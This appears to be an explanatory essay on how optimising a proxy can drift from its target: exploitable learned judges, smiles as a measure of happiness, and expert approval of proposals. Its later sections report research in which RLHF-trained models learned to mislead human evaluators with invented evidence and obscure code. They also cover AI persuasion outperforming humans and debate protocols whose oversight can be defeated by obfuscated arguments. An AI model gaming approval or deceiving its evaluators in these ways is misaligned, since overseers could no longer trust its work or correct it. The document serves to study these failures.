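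### Typical cases and a search for high scores

A judge can be excellent on nearly everything it meets and still fail against a search for its errors. In the early 2020s, researchers froze a Go program that played better than any human and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent specifically to beat it, which the opponent did reliably. The program had trained against copies of itself, and winning those games had never required finding the weaknesses that the new opponent found. In the same line of research, giving a defender a large amount of search made it harder to exploit, and training it against varied attackers increased the computation an attack required, but neither measure made it immune.

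How much an optimiser exploits a learned judge depends on how the two are connected. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers "helpers", learned models that help to train or check a main system. A helper is most at risk of exploitation when its output is the main system's training signal, or when the main system understands its own situation. The risk is lower when the main system pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the main system's inner workings. Hibbard's recogniser is the higher-risk kind, because its score would be the machine's training signal.

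Some learned judges carry over further than others. In one experiment, researchers selected pairs of faces on which different models disagreed and asked 864 people how dissimilar the faces were. Networks that had learned to identify faces, classify objects or infer the physical causes of an image matched people's judgements most robustly. Training on natural images usually worked better than training on synthetic ones. Pairs chosen for disagreement are a harder test than an ordinary accuracy test, but a search for the pair that one model rates most extremely could turn up far stranger images.

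### Agents that do not try to fool themselves

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that nobody will build a judge able to withstand a superintelligent search, but he argued in 2022 that a good agent would not need one. He was criticising the "grader-optimiser", an agent whose main aim is to get a high evaluation.

He tells a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the boy cares only about plans that his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. In the other, he cares about working hard and behaving well. The two boys act alike at first. As the first boy gets cleverer, he notices flaws in his mother's judgement. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she scores plans that involve the teacher slightly higher. Eventually he finds that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees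 would earn a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second boy has no reason to look for such scribbles, because they involve no hard work.

Turner thinks the difficulty comes from the design of a grader-optimiser, an AI built to maximise a judge's ratings, rather than from the complexity of human values. A superintelligent grader-optimiser would exploit its judge even if its task were to plant flowers or play noughts and crosses. He thinks values are many learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations, rather than a formula to maximise. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school, although neither has perfect values.

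He also expects an agent that can reflect on its own thinking to protect itself. If it wants diamonds, it can foresee that some lines of thought would make it overestimate how many diamonds a plan will produce. It avoids them because following them would lead to fewer diamonds. People do something similar when they put off an important decision because they know they are in a bad mood.

The argument weakens the case that failure is inevitable, since a flaw in an agent's values does damage only if the agent's thinking leads it to the flaw. But a rough code sketch Turner added shows that much work remains. The agent samples five changes to its current plan, adopts the first that it expects to yield more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Each step is small, but a long series of steps selected by the same evaluation is still a search for a high score. The protection has to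 come from what the agent considers and from its ability to predict which thoughts would mislead it.

Critics replied that expecting training to instil exactly the intended values is as unrealistic as expecting a perfect judge. If both fall short, they argued, a grader-optimiser manipulates its judge, while an agent trained to hold the values itself competes with people for resources to serve values they do not share. Turner answered that values need not be perfect to be good enough, which again raises Grace's question about the size of d. Another critic doubted that the presence of a judge was the important difference, since a judge built from a billion learned patterns could also lose a few of them without much change in its verdicts.

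A participant in the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* could think of no design for a powerful reinforcement-learning agent that would avoid searching for high-scoring plans. Language models have no separate planning module, so in the participant's view they need to withstand hostile inputs mainly because the public can supply them. But developers train many language models against reward models, and that training selects for high scores whether or not the finished model plans.

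Grace offers an economic reason to expect less searching. No physical computer can maximise fully, so real agents differ in how close they come. If the systems that come closest tend to cause harm whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers will often prefer systems that carry out a role predictably, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She admits that buyers may still choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on others.

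### Must a small error in values be disastrous?

Much of this dispute depends on the claim that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a worthless outcome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the best general argument he knows for this claim is extremal Goodhart, applied to a set of options so vast that the one ranked best by the wrong values may be no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter. He does not find the argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation between the two sets of values breaks down.

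He adds that the argument, as usually stated, applies to people too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated pleasure, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Taken far enough, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self after a book has slightly changed their mind.

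One could accept that conclusion, or suppose that people would converge after enough reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. Otherwise the argument proves too much and has to be limited. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than a machine indifferent to human values. If so, some differences in values are survivable even under strong optimisation. It remains open whether an AI's differences would be survivable, and Yudkowsky gives a reason to worry that they would not be. Failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

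Whether an error is "small" depends on what kind it is. Suppose a future's value is the square root of (novelty × pleasure), and there are 100 units of resources to divide between the two. The best division is 50 each, for a value of 50. A machine that ignores novelty gives it nothing, so the value is zero, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that losing one component destroys everything. But a machine that gives pleasure 10 per cent too much weight (by maximising novelty × pleasure^1.1) divides the resources about 47.6 to 52.4, and the value falls by only about 0.1 per cent. Grace has this second kind of error in mind when she asks how valuing satisfaction slightly more than joy could be a catastrophe.

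Suppose the machine weights both components correctly, but its judge accepts an imitation of pleasure that takes 1 per cent fewer resources to produce. The machine then produces the imitation instead of real pleasure. Its score rises by about half a per cent, and the true value falls to zero. If the training data didn't include the imitation, the judge could have made no errors on that data.

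## What smiles show about happiness, and what rewarding them does

The imitation pleasure in that example is invented, but people fake smiles every day. A shop assistant can smile at a customer while feeling bored or miserable. Psychologists have measured how well smiles track happiness in ordinary life, and employers and engineers have tried to get more smiles.

### Smiles in company

Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed when people smiled in public places. Over 1,793 balls at a bowling alley, bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study of 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins but often smiled while facing their friends. Fans at an ice hockey game (3,726 faces) smiled both when they were socializing and when their team did well. The 663 pedestrians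 observed were much more likely to smile when they were talking, but only slightly more likely to smile in good weather. Kraut and Johnston concluded that smiling is strongly linked to social motives but only erratically linked to emotion.

In 1980 the American senator William Proxmire mocked the public funding of this research with his Golden Fleece Award. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut replies that the research was a serious study of how human expressions evolved, and that others have replicated it several times. *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, by Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, gives the rates from the original work and two later studies.

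| People observed | Smiling while interacting | Smiling while not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers, 1979 | 42% | 4% |
| Ice hockey fans, 1979 | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians, 1979 | 62% | 12% |
| Olympic gold medallists, 1995 | up to 76% of the time | 10% behind the podium, 3% during the anthem |
| Bowlers after a strike, 2003 | 78% | 9% |
| Football fans after a goal, 2003 | 70% | 7% |

The medallists are the most informative group because the researchers later asked some of them how they had felt. They reported being about equally happy throughout the ceremony, but their smiling depended on whether they were interacting with other people.

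Matsumoto and Willingham disputed such findings in 2006, using a professional photographer's pictures of judo fighters at the Athens Olympics. Of 40 fighters who had just won a medal match, 29 showed a Duchenne smile, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as raising the lips. Psychologists have often treated this smile as the spontaneous sign of real happiness.

Crivelli and colleagues thought still photographs were an unsystematic sample, so they coded video of 174 judo victories frame by frame for the first five to seven seconds. Only 33 winners produced a Duchenne smile, and 31 of them were interacting with others at the time. Among the winners of medal matches, the fairest comparison with Athens, 24 of 78 produced a Duchenne smile, less than a third.

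They conclude that happiness does not predict smiling, but their data support a weaker claim. Every fighter had just won, so there was no unhappy group for comparison. They also asked 20 medallists to rate their happiness from 0 to 7. Those who had shown a Duchenne smile averaged 6.3 and the others 5.3. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant, but it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, no smaller than the average from much larger collections of studies.

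### How much a smile reveals

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether particular facial movements reveal particular emotions. It draws on an early version of a meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 people. Across six emotions, including happiness, the expected expression appeared in about 19 per cent of emotional episodes. The strength of the expression correlated with the strength of the emotion at an average of 0.32.

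In the published version of *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) put the average correlation at 0.30. Average co-occurrence was 0.13 in studies that looked for the complete expression and 0.23 when partial expressions counted too. Results varied considerably between samples, and they concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted expressions.

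*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on that paper, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It says the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that the result for happiness would be stronger if the main analysis had included studies of "amusement" and studies that compared the same person at different moments.

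Much of this disagreement is about what the correlation is used for. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that feelings affect faces, but it is too weak to make smiling a good measure of one person's happiness. If smiling and happiness were normally distributed with that correlation, the person who smiled more in a random pair would be the happier one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

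Part of the weakness may come from how happiness is measured. Barrett and colleagues point out that every measure of emotion relies on somebody's judgement, often the person's own report. If those reports correlated at 0.7 with real feelings, and their errors were unrelated to smiling, a measured correlation of 0.30 between smiling and reported happiness would correspond to a true one of about 0.43.

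The low rates above describe how often happy people smile. To infer happiness from smiles, we also need to know how often people smile when they are not happy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is happy half the time and smiles in 20 per cent of her happy moments. If she smiles in 2 per cent of her other moments, she is happy 91 per cent of the times she smiles. If she smiles in 15 per cent of them, the figure drops to 57 per cent. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report this false-positive rate, but they cite evidence that people can produce Duchenne smiles deliberately when they are not happy, and that such smiles often signal affiliation or submission.

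Smiles have also been validated as a sign of happiness in fewer settings than their familiarity suggests. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events among people in small, remote societies. Even in industrialised countries, people who pose an emotion come closer to the textbook expression than people who feel it. A recogniser trained on posed photographs might therefore learn what people think happiness looks like.

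Other psychologists expect better results from studying a wider range of facial expressions. Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Passions*, argue for describing emotion and expression along many dimensions instead of sorting them into six kinds. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* applies this approach to 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A machine that used all 12 would track emotion better than a smile detector, but people could still learn to fake expressions for it.

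### Smiling as a job requirement

Many service employers require staff to smile at customers. Psychologists call the effort of meeting such rules emotional labour and distinguish two ways of doing it. *Revisiting the Effect of Emotional Labor* uses the smile to illustrate the difference. In deep acting, workers smile because they are genuinely happy to serve the customer, while in surface acting they change only their facial expression.

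*On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011), a meta-analysis by Hülsheger et al., combined 494 correlations from 95 independent studies. Surface acting, and the conflict between felt emotions and the employer's rules, correlated at 0.39 to 0.48 with signs of impaired well-being. Deep acting was only weakly linked to well-being, but it correlated at 0.37 with customer satisfaction. *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, Humphrey's later analysis of 175 studies of burnout and job satisfaction, also found that emotional labour can harm or benefit workers, depending on which kind of acting they use.

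The same rule can therefore leave smiling a reliable proxy for happiness in one worker and make it unreliable in another. An observer who sees only their faces may not know which has happened. In the invented example, a rule that made the woman smile at every moment would raise her smiling rate to 100 per cent both when she was happy and when she was not. A smile would then give no information about her mood, and anyone who saw one could only fall back on the original 50 per cent chance that she was happy. This is decoupling by the causal variant of Goodhart's law, since someone has acted on the measure directly.

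Reversal would require the demand for smiles to make workers less happy. The strain figures fit this but do not establish it, because they are correlations, and already exhausted workers may have to fake more of their smiles. Diary studies that follow workers from day to day are somewhat better evidence. According to *Persona-mediated dissociation*, which reviews this research, they suggest that surface acting interferes with recovery after work more reliably than deep acting does. Even so, comparing workers who fake smiles with workers who don't is different from comparing workplaces with and without a smiling rule.

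Newshub's *Canon only allows smiling employees into Chinese office* (2021), citing the *Financial Times*, describes cameras that a Canon subsidiary installed in late 2020. Staff had to smile to enter the office, and the cameras also controlled room bookings and printing. Canon said it wanted to make the office more cheerful after COVID-19.

Everyone who gets through such a door has smiled, so you can't tell from a smile there whether an employee is cheerful or resentful. According to PetaPixel's *Canon Uses AI Cameras That Only Let Smiling Workers Inside Offices* (2021), a Canon spokesperson explained that most people are too shy to smile, but once they get used to it they carry on without the system and the atmosphere improves. This claim that smiling causes good feeling rests on the company's impression. One worker complained on the social network Weibo that companies were now manipulating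 employees' emotions as well as their time.

A better detector would not necessarily solve the problem. Teh's *'Every smile you fake'* describes another Chinese system whose developers claim it can recognise a faked smile. If the detector relies on the eye movements of a Duchenne smile, people who can pose one will pass. The requirement would then select for better acting, and only deep acting also involves feeling the emotion.

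### Machines trained on faces

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve a drawing program. The program, Sketch RNN, had learned from a large collection of human doodles to draw common objects and animals. Each of its sketches starts as a list of 128 numbers, which the program converts into pen strokes.

The researchers first ran a pilot study in which seven people rated 30 sketches in front of a webcam. Ratings correlated at 0.58 with contentment in the viewer's face and 0.55 with amusement, and correlated negatively with signs of concentration and sadness. These correlations are much stronger than the averages in the reviews, but with a sample of 30, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

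Next, 28 people looked at 334 sketches while a network measured their expressions. A second network learned to predict the reaction to a sketch from the 128 numbers that represented it. A third learned to adjust those numbers to improve the predicted reaction, with a gate that controlled how far the new numbers moved from the original sketch's. The reward favoured contentment and amusement and penalised concentration and sadness.

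Jaques and colleagues tested the result in two double-blind experiments. In the first, with 76 viewers, the new sketches produced more amusement and less sadness than the old ones. Both differences were narrowly statistically significant, and the other two measures improved, but not significantly. The second experiment matters more here because it measured the target separately from the proxy, by asking 79 people which of two sketches they preferred. They chose the new model's sketch 2,843 times and the old model's 1,770 times, or 62 per cent to 38.

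The signal remained useful despite many errors. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own faces on the screen, and one beamed at a scribble. Expressions also drifted as people saw more sketches. But the model could not exploit most of these errors, because it had no control over the webcam display or what viewers thought of AI. It could only choose among sketches that a program trained on human doodles could draw, and the easiest way to improve the predicted reaction was apparently to replace scribbles with recognisable animals.

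The model learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces, which is one hint of a shortcut. People may simply like such cats, but they may also smile back at a smiling face regardless of the quality of the drawing. If so, a stronger search over more kinds of picture could have put smiles on every picture. The researchers compared only one level of optimisation with the starting model, so nobody knows whether more optimisation would have helped or hurt. They also suggested that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against human interests, but they could not test this with a program that can only draw.

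In another project, *Face valuing* (2016), a system learned which grip suited each object while its user made simple, repeatable expressions of pleasure or displeasure, as instructed. It adapted faster than a conventional system in most settings. Because the user chose the expressions in order to train the machine, the face worked much like a button. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests whether a system can learn from feedback predicted from a trainer's face, without the usual reward from the task.

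*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) converts facial features directly into rewards, without first deciding which emotion they express. It also mentions an earlier experiment closer to the thought experiment about smile-maximising machines. Researchers estimated how likely people were to smile during a task, then biased an agent towards behaviour that would raise the estimate, which improved the agent's exploration.

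More recent work mostly combines reactions with other evidence. In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) found that several facial movements were highly correlated with people's opinions of computer-generated images. Adding a score based on those movements to existing scoring models brought the models closer to human preferences. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used gaze and mouse movements instead of smiles. They recorded 59 people reading a language model's answers to 1,336 questions, and raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55 to 64 per cent. In all this work, the researchers treated the user's reaction as evidence of quality, and aimed to improve pictures, answers or task performance rather than to make the user happier.

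### The cheapest way to get a smile

These successes leave the larger worry open, as a bowling alley shows. Improving someone's game takes months and, by Kraut and Johnston's observations, does not reliably make them smile. Turning them round to face their friends takes a second. If the turn accounts for the difference between 4 and 42 per cent, a machine rewarded for smiles would turn bowlers round instead of improving their game. That would do no harm, and they might enjoy the company, but any happiness they gained would be a by-product of getting them to smile.

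Happiness causes some smiles. In studies done mostly in laboratories, people exposed to something meant to evoke happiness make the expected facial expression more often than chance would predict. But being in company also seems to cause smiles, an employer's instruction certainly does, and most people can smile at will. The effect of smiling on happiness appears to be much weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature* (Coles, 2017) describes the effects of facial expressions on emotional experience as "small and variable". A machine that obtained smiles by some route other than happiness would therefore probably add little happiness.

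None of these experiments tested a machine with such a choice. A direct test would give a system several ways to make a user smile, such as solving the user's problem, flattering them or asking them to smile for the camera. Researchers would train it on smiles in stages. They would ask users how they felt at each stage and again a week later, and keep those answers out of the training signal. The system would need an easier way to get a smile than making someone happy, but it would not have to be a powerful AI.

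## Expert judgement of proposals made to win approval

Winning an expert's approval usually takes a decent proposal, and planning departments, scientific journals and investors all depend on this. Their target is a sound proposal, and their proxy is the verdict of someone qualified to judge it. AI developers depend on a similar proxy when they train reward models on people's judgements.

### Why approval is usually informative

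A city might have an engineer review plans for its flood defences. Most people who send her plans have spent years learning to build walls and sluices, and few have studied how to persuade her in particular. Their easiest way to improve their chances of approval is usually to improve the plan.

She can also usually find their mistakes. An honest mistake occurs where the author lacked knowledge, and nothing steers it towards the parts of a plan that she checks least. If she checks four fifths of each plan, she will look in the right place for about four fifths of such mistakes. She will find fewer if she and the author had the same training and overlook the same things.

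A careful description of the river's bed is also easier to write for someone who has surveyed it than for someone who would have to invent the details and keep them consistent. The economist Michael Spence analysed signals of this kind in 1973. A signal is informative when it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates, so that only those who have the quality find it worth producing.

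These protections weaken when authors select their plans for her approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all plans are sound, and that she approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. Then 90 per cent of the plans she approves are sound. Now suppose the authors can predict her reactions. They write several versions of each plan, each with an independent chance of passing, and submit one she will approve, if there is one. With five versions, 41 per cent of unsound plans pass, and 71 per cent of approved plans are sound. With twenty versions, 88 per cent of unsound plans pass, and 53 per cent of approved plans are sound, barely better than the 50 per cent she would get by approving everything.

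This calculation treats her mistakes as random. If she always recognised a certain flaw, however the authors worded it, rewording the plan would not help them. They would have to try different plans until they found one with a flaw that she always missed. That might take longer, but she would then approve the plan every time she read it.

All of this can happen without any intent to deceive her. If an author did set out to manipulate a reviewer, approval would be even less informative.

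People rarely have time to write twenty versions of a proposal, or know one reader well enough to predict their judgement. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI persuasion, points out that an AI system can produce many candidate responses and keep the most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among drafts from a team of speechwriters. The system also never gets tired, and it has no reputation to protect as a human author does.

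### When polished writing became cheap

Language models have made polished writing much easier to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this affected hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

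They used a language model to grade how well each proposal fitted the job, using nine questions such as whether the applicant understood the purpose of the task. Questions about tailoring counted double, proposals copied from earlier ones lost those marks, and the maximum score was 18. The website's click records showed that before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, applicants took about a minute and a half on average between opening an advertisement and applying.

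A given freelancer tended to write a higher-scoring proposal after spending longer on it, and hired freelancers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Then, in April 2023, the website introduced a tool that wrote proposals for some paying members. By 2024, the tool's proposals had an average score of 11.9, more than twice the average before the tool. Among these proposals, those that took longer scored lower.

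| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all proposals, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None detectable |
| Change in that chance when a freelancer spends twice as long applying, at the same score | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

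The last row is calculated from Galdin and Silbert's regression results. It suggests that effort was still a sign of a good freelancer in 2024, but employers could no longer detect it in the writing. The scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer predicted who would do the job well.

The proxy separated from its target here, but the correlation between them did not turn negative. Employers noticed and gave the proposals less weight, so the main harm was the loss of a useful signal. To estimate the effect of that loss, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able freelancers tend to have higher costs in the model, so they lose out when applicants can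 compete only on price. These shifts were not observed on the website itself.

Scientific papers offer a second case. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without formal publication. They examined complex writing, meaning long sentences and long words, as a signal of merit. Earlier research had linked the two, perhaps because precise writing about difficult work takes care.

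To find papers written with AI help, the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choice with that of the originals, and looked for the same traces in later abstracts. Among preprints posted since 2023, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they lacked these traces, but less likely if they had them. Three other features of style, including promotional language, showed the same reversal.

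Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, this time using reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. Reviewers gave lower scores to AI-assisted papers with more complicated prose, so on the whole they were not fooled by it. Complicated prose no longer worked as a shortcut for judging quality, but reviewers who read the papers could apparently still find reasons to mark them down. The study cannot show whether those scores were right, because both of its measures of quality are forms of expert approval.

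The comparison is also between different papers by different people. Authors with weak results may use a language model more, which would produce a reversal even if the model made no individual paper worse. The detector also probably misses papers whose authors edited the model's text thoroughly, so careless authors may be overrepresented in the AI-assisted group.

Reviewers will probably need shortcuts more than before, because researchers who started using language models posted 36 to 60 per cent more preprints, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who did not. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that overloaded editors may use an author's reputation or university as a shortcut, which would cancel some of the benefit of language models for scientists who write in a second language.

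### Training a model to be approved

In both of these cases the writing improved for everyone at once, and no author was optimising against a particular reader. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training does optimise for approval, using two small language models and two tasks.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The training signal came from a reward model. One version had learned from people's evaluations of answers to such questions, and another from general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, a model wrote a computer program and received a reward if the program passed its two easiest tests. This reward simulated the judgement of people who check a program by trying a few simple inputs.

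The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. The readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether the model produced an output before or after training.

| | Passages, specialised reward model | Passages, general reward model | Programming |
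|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed. The readers' error rate after training with the specialised reward model was 58.5 per cent on questions with two possible answers, higher than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

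The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, although those tests were not used in training. The programmers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

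Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on what looked like a clear case of approval separating from quality under ordinary training, and found problems in the code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models were not given the passage, so they could not score answers for correctness. The model in training received only a short piece from the beginning, which GPT-4o rated too short to settle the question in about 87 per cent of cases. In the researchers' own runs with the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers and then argued for it.

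They repeated the training with the general reward model after giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52 to about 50. When they kept the new model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from restoring the missing text. They found a milder form of the problem in the programming task, where roughly a third of the task descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings.

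Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain models for the other two set-ups. The finding that the original evaluators accepted more wrong answers still stands, but its cause is in doubt. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, since human judges often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues answered that developers would normally treat such truncation as a bug, and that the original paper never mentioned it. They accept that training on approval gives a model some incentive to mislead, and add that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

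Together, the two studies suggest that the result of optimising for approval depends heavily on whether a system can earn that approval by being right. A model that could not see the passage could improve only by arguing better. Once it could find the correct answer, giving that answer was the easier way to score highly. With the proposals people most want help with, such as a cure for an untreatable disease, a system might again be unable to find a plan that works but still able to write one that sounds as if it would.

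### How persuasive AI has become

The models in that experiment were weak by current standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, which compared leading AI systems with people of proven skill at persuasion. Nearly 7,000 people took part in about 19,000 typed conversations. In most of them, an AI system or a human tried to persuade the participant to support a policy position, and the participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

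Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 14. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. After two further practice sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they averaged 9.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

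Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, although the canvassers' company had raised funds for that charity for years.

The experiments do not show that AI could persuade an engineer to approve a dangerous flood wall. Most of these policy questions have no agreed right answer, and the participants were members of the public who had not been asked to look for errors. An engineer can check a drawing with calculations that no argument will change.

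Two of the findings are still worrying for reviewers. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also largely failed to recognise inaccurate claims, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to how much they felt the other side had made things up. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew less and by 5.4 points among those who knew more, though few participants can have been experts.

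When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting the length of proposals and giving reviewers plenty of time might remove part of the advantage in the same way, although nobody has tested this on technical plans.

In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the shift due to AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift due to human persuaders was no longer detectable. Such fading would be less reassuring for a plan, because a reviewer approves it once and the builders may finish before her opinion changes.

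### Checking a proposal is often easier than writing one

So far the reader has had to judge the whole proposal without help, but many proposals are much easier to check than to produce. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in under a minute that 83 × 97 is right. The same check would expose a wrong pair, however cleverly its author argued for it. If every proposal could be checked this way, approval would be safe to optimise.

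A 200-step plan for a building, medicine or law may need every step to work, so a reviewer who approves it is in effect vouching for all of them. If one step is wrong and she has time to check only 20, she has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Someone who already knows the flaw can point her to it, leaving her only one step to check.

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model decides between them. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent.

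*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. A simple program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. These judges did not know whether the adviser was arguing for the right answer.

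| Help given to the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers made the AI systems more persuasive with best-of-N selection, in which a second model picked from up to 16 arguments the one it predicted the judge would find most convincing. With a single adviser, stronger selection made the AI judges less accurate, because it helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. In a debate, the same kind of selection made the judges more accurate. The proxy was the judge's approval in both cases, so an opponent can apparently make optimising for approval improve accuracy.

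Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the debaters were stronger than the judge only because they had read the story. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. They also note that the models had been through training that favours honesty, and that it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

### Arguments that neither side can check

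A more basic difficulty is that the opponent may be unable to find a flaw. In the kind of debate that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses, debater A divides a hard question into smaller ones and answers each. Debater B picks one answer to dispute, and the debate continues on that point. But A may be able to divide the question so that exactly one answer is false and neither debater can feasibly work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

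The standard example concerns prime numbers. Suppose A claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A could divide the possible values of the smaller factor into a thousand ranges and assert of each range that it contains no factor. One of these assertions is false. B may know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but to win the debate B has to pick out the false assertion, and nobody knows a quick way to find the factors of such a number. If B guesses, the chance of being right is one in a thousand.

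The paper proposes that B should give a probability for each answer instead of naming the false one. This may let B cast doubt on A's conclusion without finding the flaw. For illustration, if B gives each of the thousand assertions a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent. A cannot easily prove that any particular estimate is wrong, because A does not know where the flaw is either. An honest A could raise the estimates by defending the individual steps.

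The same arithmetic suggests that an honest argument with a thousand steps also fails to convince unless A can raise the estimates very close to certainty, so the method probably suits arguments that can still convince despite a little doubt about each step. The paper's main result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and real judges and models may not behave like them.

### Recent tests of debate

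Questions about a story can be settled by its text, but many real proposals have no such text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text and relied on knowing more than the judges. The researchers recruited people outside the relevant fields as judges and arranged for about half to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

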